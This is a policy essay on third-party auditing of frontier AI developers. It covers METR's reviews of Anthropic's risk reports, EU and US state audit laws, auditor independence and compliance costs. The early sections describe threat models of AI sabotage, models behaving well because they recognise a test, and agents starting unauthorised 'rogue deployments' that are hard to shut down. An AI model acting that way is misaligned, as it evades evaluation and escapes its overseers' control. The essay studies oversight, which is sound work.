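Brundage and colleagues found in their survey that few evaluators had more than API access. Most assessments examined a model at one moment and covered little of how the company managed risk. Companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back, and some did not name the evaluators they had used. Still, British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Common rules are starting to appear. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on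 the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Anthropic's risk reports have received some of the most detailed outside reviews. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) obtained internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report followed in March 2026. It concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous action by a model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was low along eight routes, such as the model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low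 but not negligible, with two major objections:

- The model might have behaved well because it recognised that Anthropic was testing it.
- Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

The reviewers added that they were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence available without special access.

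Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's judgments. Anthropic told METR that its scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check of those tasks largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed faults in the method of an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Because of these faults, the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments. Neither disclosure was in Anthropic's report.

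Anthropic sent a revised version of the report during the review. METR (2026) reviewed both versions separately and recommended that readers consult its review of the original. This is a good practice for auditors, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before publication and readers would never learn how reliable the original was.

An auditor can accept a company's conclusion without being convinced by the company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The reviewers found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but they accepted it because of their own tests and because there were no public reports that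 the model had automated any key field.

#### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

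The companies could not veto the report, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information, and they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. The evaluators noted a redaction only if they considered it highly relevant to their conclusions. They also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because their work depends on good relations with the companies. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to leave out such claims.

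#### Deeper access and heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a lighter review under older terms. They had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither.

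The first results from a high-access assessment came out in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

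That disagreement is useful to the public, and an examiner with less access might not have been able to support it. But readers cannot check how the evaluators weighed the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR for the conclusion instead of Anthropic.

### Access under the EU Code

All these reviews depended on the company's consent. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to giving outsiders two kinds of access to models with systemic risk.

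Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model as part of the full risk assessment before its release. The developer must give them suitable access, which may include the model's internals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide relevant information, computing power and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

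Under one of two exemptions, a developer may go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the developer assesses the applicants' qualifications itself, it could qualify for this exemption by setting requirements that no applicant meets.

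The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that was on sale before the Code was published in July 2025, even if no outsider ever evaluated it, as long as the developer understands it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

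A developer may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Once the developer has assessed the new model and reported on it to the AI Office, that model can become the reference for the next one. Ten successive gains of 2% would compound to about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), possibly without an outside evaluation at any step. The developer must justify each use of the exemption to the AI Office, which could notice the repeated small gains.

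After release, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available. The developer can provide this access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by making the model downloadable. The "similarly safe" exemption applies here too. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but they write the criteria themselves.

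The access is for studying systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is only one of the examples it must consider when identifying other systemic risks. A researcher studying bias in hiring might therefore not be entitled to a less guarded version of the vendor's underlying model.

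#### Legal protection for researchers

Someone who attacks a public model to find its faults may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could respond by closing the account or suing. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against their independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not:

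- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully;
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the developer's published procedure for disclosing faults.

That procedure may not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. The developer may delay longer only when exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. It could justify a longer delay if the findings included a way to bypass a model's bioweapons safeguards, but not to avoid embarrassment over a poor test score.

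The promise does not clearly protect researchers the developer has not accepted as evaluators, and, like the rest of the Code, it carries no fine of its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, legal protections for good-faith research and auditing. The protection would apply only to those who followed established good practice, so that careless auditors could not escape liability. A safe harbour in a statute would protect researchers better than the Code's promise, because a court could apply it directly if the developer sued.

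### Access under the Illinois audit law

Illinois gives audit access only to the auditor that a large frontier developer hires. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit is broader than evaluation under the EU Code in one respect, because the auditor must examine the company's internal controls and its compliance with its own safety framework, while EU evaluators mainly test models.

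The standard is vaguer about testing. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, and the Act does not mention model internals, model versions with fewer safeguards, or staff interviews. An auditor could argue that rerunning a test is reasonably necessary to check whether the developer ran it as its framework requires, and the developer might reply that the original test records are enough. The audit provisions do not name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly, although a developer that refused necessary access would risk a penalty.

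The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act lists restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, as well as confidentiality terms and a requirement to work on the developer's premises. It does not require that these rules leave the auditor able to do the work. For example, it would be nearly impossible to compare a long safety framework with hundreds of release decisions without taking notes.

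The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

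### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about deep access. Every person who can reach a model's weights is another possible source of a leak, and detailed results from weapons tests could help a criminal. An auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas from one to the other. Privacy law and export controls may also limit who can see certain data.

Brundage and colleagues describe several methods that AI auditors could borrow from industries with similar problems. Examiners can work on the company's premises or on laptops that the company monitors. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm can also divide the work so that few people see everything, and accept legal liability for leaks.

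These methods largely resolve the security objection at the two lower assurance levels, because an examiner can test a model on the developer's servers without a copy of the weights. But a developer that supplies the computers may be able to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. The test environment therefore has to hide the tests from the developer as well as protect the developer's secrets.

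A *secure enclave*, a protected area within a processor, may eventually let an examiner test a developer's model without either side seeing what the other has supplied. The model and the test run together inside the enclave. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so neither developers nor regulators can yet cite it as a full substitute for human access.

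Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting publication than for limiting access. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and even people who want slower AI development might share it, but it doesn't apply to an examiner who can keep the information confidential. Readers still need to know how much a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see. METR had negotiated the right to tell them. A law could require every auditor to list what it asked for, what the company refused, and which findings rest on redacted material.

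The law could also discourage developers from refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. Developers would then have a reason to look for a secure way to show the evidence, because withholding it would count against them in the published report.

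## Auditor independence, and what earlier audit mandates achieved

An auditor with full access may still be lenient if the company can hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors. New York City and the European Union already require audits of algorithms, with similar arrangements for choosing and paying the auditor. In New York City, few employers published an audit, and in the EU the first reports lacked technical depth. American financial audits probably improved after a reform in 2002, but that reform also created a public body to inspect the auditors, and no AI law yet in force provides for one.

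### An Illinois audit from appointment to publication

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain" an outside auditor from 1 January 2028. It sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that appoints an auditor in March 2028 might not receive a report until 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may lack the safety expertise, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. But Daniel Didech, a state lawmaker, says in a local news report, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms already have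 the capabilities. Both views could be right if the two kinds of firm work together, and the Act allows an accounting firm to bring in specialists on contract.

The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, such as shares, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the results, for example by paying a bonus for a clean report. It does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, such as advice on writing its safety framework, though a consulting contract might count as a financial interest. It also sets no limit on how many years one firm may do the audit, and it lets the lead auditor go to work for the developer afterwards.

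The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, the part of the Act on frameworks and model reports;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, and how the firm manages such conflicts;
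- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

An audit's findings depend heavily on how the auditor interprets "substantially" and "material". Suppose a developer promised to test 12 new versions before release and skipped one. A strict auditor would list the omission as a material deviation and ask why it happened, but a lenient one could judge it immaterial and leave it out, and readers would have no way of knowing about the skipped test.

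The developer, not the auditor, publishes the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions", so they have no express right to the full text. The auditor can check the redactions in the developer's framework, but the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so the next year's auditor may be the first outsider to see whether those redactions were necessary.

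The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model on the market, plus five years. If it withdrew its last frontier model in 2035, it would have to keep the 2028 report until 2040. A court could therefore order the developer to produce the report long after the audit.

### Rules for auditors in California, New York and Virginia

California has made rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes the governor linking the two laws he signed on 9 September to "recent incidents". The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them market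 rates, on the same condition as in Illinois. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

SB 813 gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This may also tempt companies to look for a lenient auditor, because the provision refers to an audit being performed and does not mention the auditor's findings.

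The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", SB 813's term for an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this, so an auditor can join the developer within days of finishing the audit.

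Two identical New York bills would require audits and regulate the auditors. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) dates from May and New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) from July. A large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" every year, and from 2029 it could choose only state-accredited firms. The state could make a verifier's employees wait before taking jobs with developers. It would also decide how much access verifiers need and how much their reports must contain.

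The New York bills go further than Illinois in three ways. A verifier would have to say whether the developer's redactions were lawful, where its framework was too unclear to check, and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. The verifier itself would publish the summary within 60 days. Officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. If the bills do not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends this month, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

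Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (HB 797, 2026) requires the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state should have a framework for verification organisations and whether it should license them. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. At the federal level, DLA Piper notes that the draft Great American AI Act would have the government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire.

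### Why the auditor's fee matters

A ban on tying the fee to the results does not stop an auditor from thinking about next year's fee. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer. The developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a critical one. If the chance of renewal each year is *r*, the auditor can expect

r / (1 − r)

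further years of work. That is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 years for an auditor who is always favourable and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 year for one who is always critical. Leniency is worth eight more years, or $4 million.

The auditor also has a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. But the fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Reputation deters leniency only if someone is likely to expose it. In the example above, if the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $4 million / 0.05 = $80 million to deter leniency. Exposure may be less likely for AI safety than for accounts, because a developer can skip a test for years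 without causing a disaster, whereas a company that invents its profits usually runs out of money.

*Rotation* limits how long the auditor can keep the client. With a maximum of five years, an auditor who has just finished the first report can expect at most four more. The expected number of further years is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.1 for the favourable auditor and 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.9 for the critical one, so leniency is now worth about $1.1 million, falling to nothing in the fifth year. But each new auditor has to learn how the company works, and there may be few others to choose from.

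*Assignment by a regulator* removes the incentive, provided the regulator does not favour lenient auditors. The UK's Online Safety Act has a version of this, in which the regulator, Ofcom, can appoint or approve a "skilled person" to report on a platform, and the platform pays. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that these reports are meant to help Ofcom investigate a possible breach or understand a risk. The skilled person therefore works on Ofcom's questions, but only when Ofcom asks for a report.

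With *pooled fees*, every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors, so no auditor has to negotiate its fee with the company it examines. Pooling complements assignment, and does little by itself if the developer still picks the auditor. Illinois could adopt pooling fairly easily, because the state will already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act.

The evidence for combining these remedies is unusually good. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors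 and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Repeat measurements were probably essential, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to lose might otherwise do very little work.

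### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias each year, and the employer must publish the results and notify applicants. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The title reflects the difficulty of interpreting a missing report, since the employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool.

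That last possibility matters because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, says in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they are covered. An employer whose recruiters read only applications scoring at least 70 would struggle to argue that its tool is exempt, but one whose recruiters see the score beside the CV could say that it is just one factor among many.

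The number of audits grew slowly. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted about 25 companies with audits in September 2024 and reported that some employers had avoided AI hiring tools rather than have them audited. By early November, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

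Employers also have a reason to keep quiet about a bad result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity. If women passed a screening tool at 0.72 times the rate of men, this law would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool. However, rejected applicants might cite the figure in a discrimination suit, so lawyers may advise the employer to conclude that the tool is exempt. If employers follow that advice, the published audits will make the tools in general use look fairer than they are.

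#### What the auditor may decide

The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the rules do not specify how the auditor gains access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They do not establish whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

These choices can change an audit's result. One measure in the rules is the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose that, of the 400 men and 250 women who applied through the CV-screening agent, 208 men (52%) and 117 women (46.8%) scored above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.468 / 0.52 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. At the employer's cut-off of 70, however, the ratio was 0.72. An auditor who tested only the vendor's scores would publish a reassuring figure for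 a process that rejected women disproportionately in practice.

Some auditors do more than the New York law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under that law that also examine the company's governance and risk assessment. But an employer can choose an auditor who calculates only the required ratios.

#### The comptroller's findings

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city received two complaints about hiring tools, and three of the 12 test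 calls that the comptroller's staff made to its helpline reached the right department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by a technology company, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

A narrow scope that employers could interpret for themselves probably explains most of the missing audits. Enforcement was too weak to correct their interpretations, since the city mostly waited for complaints from applicants, who had little chance of knowing that a tool had rejected them. Limited access also contributed, because vendors could refuse to cooperate. The auditors' lack of independence can hardly explain why so few employers published an audit, although it may have affected the published audits.

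### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU avoided New York's difficulty with scope. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, the European Commission designates the very large platforms by name, and each must undergo an independent audit every year. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

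*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It compared how the auditors checked three duties: to explain how recommendations work and let users change them, not to use profiling to target advertisements at minors, and not to use sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target advertisements at anyone. The auditors' methods differed considerably even where the legal duty was the same, and the reports had little technical depth. This is partly because the law doesn't define terms such as "plain and intelligible language", so each platform and its auditor worked out their own meaning.

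The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for checking matters other than historical financial accounts. It comes from financial auditing and relies on inspecting documents, watching staff carry out procedures, interviewing managers, seeking confirmation from outsiders and repeating the company's own checks. These methods work well for stable systems, such as a rule that two managers must approve each payment. A recommendation system responds to each user and changes constantly, so a correct setting on the day of the audit is weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.

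Solarova and colleagues give an example of what documents can miss. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, but earlier researchers found that it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on these explanations to learn how the system worked would be using false information from the company under audit.

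One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users and observe how the platform treats them. To check the ban on profiling minors, an auditor could set up 100 accounts with a stated age of 15, have half watch football and half watch make-up videos, and record the advertisements each account receives. If 40% of the advertisements on the football accounts were for sports goods, against 10% on the others, the platform would need to explain the difference, whatever its written policy. One weakness of such tests is that small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can alter the result.

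Independence is harder to assess. The Act's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not sell the platform related services for 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. Solarova and colleagues still warn of "audit capture", in which auditors who depend on a platform's money become biased, and they say that critics have neglected remedies such as rotation and state-funded auditors. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, so a lack of legal access is not an obvious explanation for the shallow reports. The most likely explanation is that auditors had no agreed technical method and used the one they knew. Dependence on the client may have contributed, because an auditor hoping for another contract has little reason to propose an expensive test that might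 embarrass the platform. These were the first reports, and later ones may be better.

### Financial audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The United States Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the same firm can stay indefinitely.

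The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects a selection of the firms' audits and can punish the firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so its funding does not depend on the firms it inspects.

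DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients stopped auditing public companies after the reform. These auditors had been lower in quality than those that stayed, judging by their reviews and by how often they avoided the board's rules. Their former clients then got stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. This suggests that inspection improved quality partly by driving out weak firms.

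Better evidence comes from countries that did not let the board inspect their auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies on American stock exchanges whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups followed many of the same American rules, so the prospect of inspection probably accounts for part of the gap, but the comparison cannot fully rule out the effects of other differences between countries that refuse inspectors and those that admit them.

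Even after this improvement, the board concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% of those in 2024. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so these figures overstate the general rate, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. The board has had lapses too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using confidential information from former board employees to learn which KPMG audits the board would inspect.

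Public companies had undergone compulsory audits since the 1930s, so scope and access were not the main difficulty in finance. The reform changed both independence and enforcement. Lamoreaux's results suggest that enforcement was important to its success, since inspections could change auditors' behaviour even though clients still paid them.

### How much carries over to frontier AI

Illinois is unlikely to repeat New York City's experience of missing audits. Its law will cover perhaps ten companies, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered, so anyone can see whether a developer on the list has posted its report. The greater danger is that audits will appear on time and be as shallow as the first ones in Europe. On independence and oversight, the Illinois rules are weaker than those for platforms or public companies:

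| | Illinois audits | New York bills | EU platform audits | US financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, from accredited firms after 2028 | Platform | Committee of independent directors |
| Other paid services | No express ban | Accreditation rules could limit them | No related services for 12 months before or after | Most consulting banned |
| Longest term | No limit | No limit | 10 years in a row | 5 years for the lead partner |
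| Who supervises the auditors | Nobody in particular | State office | No dedicated body | Accounting oversight board |
| Which officials can read the full report | None has an express right | State office and Attorney General | Commission and national regulator | The audit report is public |

AI auditors also have less to measure against than financial auditors. A company cannot write its own accounting rules, but a frontier developer writes the safety framework that its auditor checks it against. If the developer commits to little in that framework, an honest auditor will have to report that it complied. The auditor may recommend improvements, and the New York bills would require a verifier to point out vague passages, but neither can make the developer commit to more.

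Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover general matters such as planning the work and keeping records, but not how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, or how low a risk of catastrophe has to be. The California Chamber of Commerce cited this gap in opposing AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied, in effect, that businesses could not work without audited accounts either, and called the register a good first step.

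Bennett's concern about quality is reasonable, but it is a better argument for writing standards quickly than for leaving auditors unregistered. SB 813 requires California to convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies for this purpose. But California's criteria are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to choose their methods without them.

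The lack of standards affects some parts of an audit much more than others:

| Statement in a developer's framework | How an auditor could check it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every new model before release" | Compare the dates of tests and releases | Which changes make a model new |
| "The head of safety can stop a release" | Read minutes, interview staff, look for past cases | Whether that person would dare to |
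| "Our tests show what the model can do" | Repeat them with better tools or further training | How much effort is enough |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Check that the developer followed its own reasoning | Whether the reasoning is right |

Financial auditors have long experience with the first two kinds of statement, and an accounting firm could check them in 2028 with only modest technical help. Checking the last two requires safety specialists, and two competent teams might disagree about them even if neither is lenient.

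A state could supervise auditors before the standards are complete by repeating some of their measurements, as was done in Gujarat. It could pick a few numerical results from each audit and pay another team to run the same tests. Suppose an auditor accepted a developer's report that its model broke into a test server in 18 of 120 attempts. If the second team got 21 out of 120, the difference could easily be chance. If it got 45, the difference would be about four times its standard error, and both the developer and the auditor would have to explain it. This method can check only results that can be measured again, so it could not settle whether a risk was acceptable.

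Supervision might also be easier for AI than for accounting. The accounting board can inspect only a small share of several thousand audits a year. With about ten developers to cover, a state office could read every audit in full and question every lead auditor, if the law gave it the unredacted reports.

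## What compliance costs, and whether it favours large developers

Developers and vendors pay for their own documents, logs and audits, and these costs rise more slowly than revenue. Critics therefore argue that mandatory safety rules protect the largest developers from competition. The objection is fairly weak against the American frontier laws, whose expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against the EU's rules for high-risk systems, because even a 40-person vendor must follow them. Its strength there depends on what the rules cost, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

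### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

A *fixed cost* is the same however much a company sells. Writing a safety framework and designing a logging system are fixed costs. An audit is largely one too, because the auditor has to learn the company's procedures regardless of how many customers it has. Other costs, such as storing logs and investigating complaints, grow with use. These are small for the CV-screening vendor, since its logs need little storage. The vendor also has to repeat its tests whenever its supplier retires a model, which costs the same whether it has 20 customers or 200.

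If a compliance programme costs $3 million a year, its weight depends almost entirely on who is paying:

| Annual revenue | Programme's share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 30% |
| $500 million | 0.6% |
| $50 billion | 0.006% |

The fixed cost forces the smallest of the three companies to charge much higher prices or accept much lower profits, whereas a cost proportional to sales would take the same share of revenue from each. The fixed cost can also keep a company out of the market, because a product that would earn $2 million a year before compliance is not worth selling once that cost is deducted.

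The table somewhat overstates large companies' advantage, because they have more products and offices to cover. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of more than 500 people at companies that follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Costs rose with size, but far more slowly than revenue.

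### Estimates for the EU AI Act

The lowest estimate is that a company providing a high-risk system would pay at most about €10,000 if it follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The European Commission made this estimate in 2021, when it proposed the law and had an interest in a low figure, and repeated it in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

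Academic papers often cite much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites Koh and colleagues' estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system, and Laurer and colleagues' estimate of up to 17% of a system's total cost. The paper argues that companies will have to automate compliance, and high figures support that argument. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same two figures and points out that costs on this scale give companies an incentive to structure their products so that the Act does not cover them. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show what a typical vendor will pay.

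For a vendor with a turnover of €6 million, the estimates have very different consequences:

| Estimate | Cost | Share of the vendor's turnover |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, with the highest verification cost | €17,500 | 0.3% |
| Laurer and colleagues, if the agent cost €1 million to build | up to €170,000 | 2.8% |
| Koh and colleagues | up to €400,000 | 6.7% |

The first would be a nuisance, but the last, €400,000, might take a year's profit. Spread over 200 employers, it would come to €2,000 each, which some would pay. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could spend €400,000 on each of 50 high-risk systems and use only 0.2% of its turnover.

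The estimates probably differ in part because they assume different kinds of company. The Commission assumed a firm that already follows standard business procedures and so would test and document its product anyway. A start-up that has never written a test plan has to pay for all the testing and documentation, and would count as a cost of the AI Act some work that a careful competitor had already done.

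ACT (2026), a trade association for small developers that lobbied for lighter rules, cites Commission impact assessments for a compliance cost of "hundreds of thousands of euros" per product. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of its 2021 assessment.

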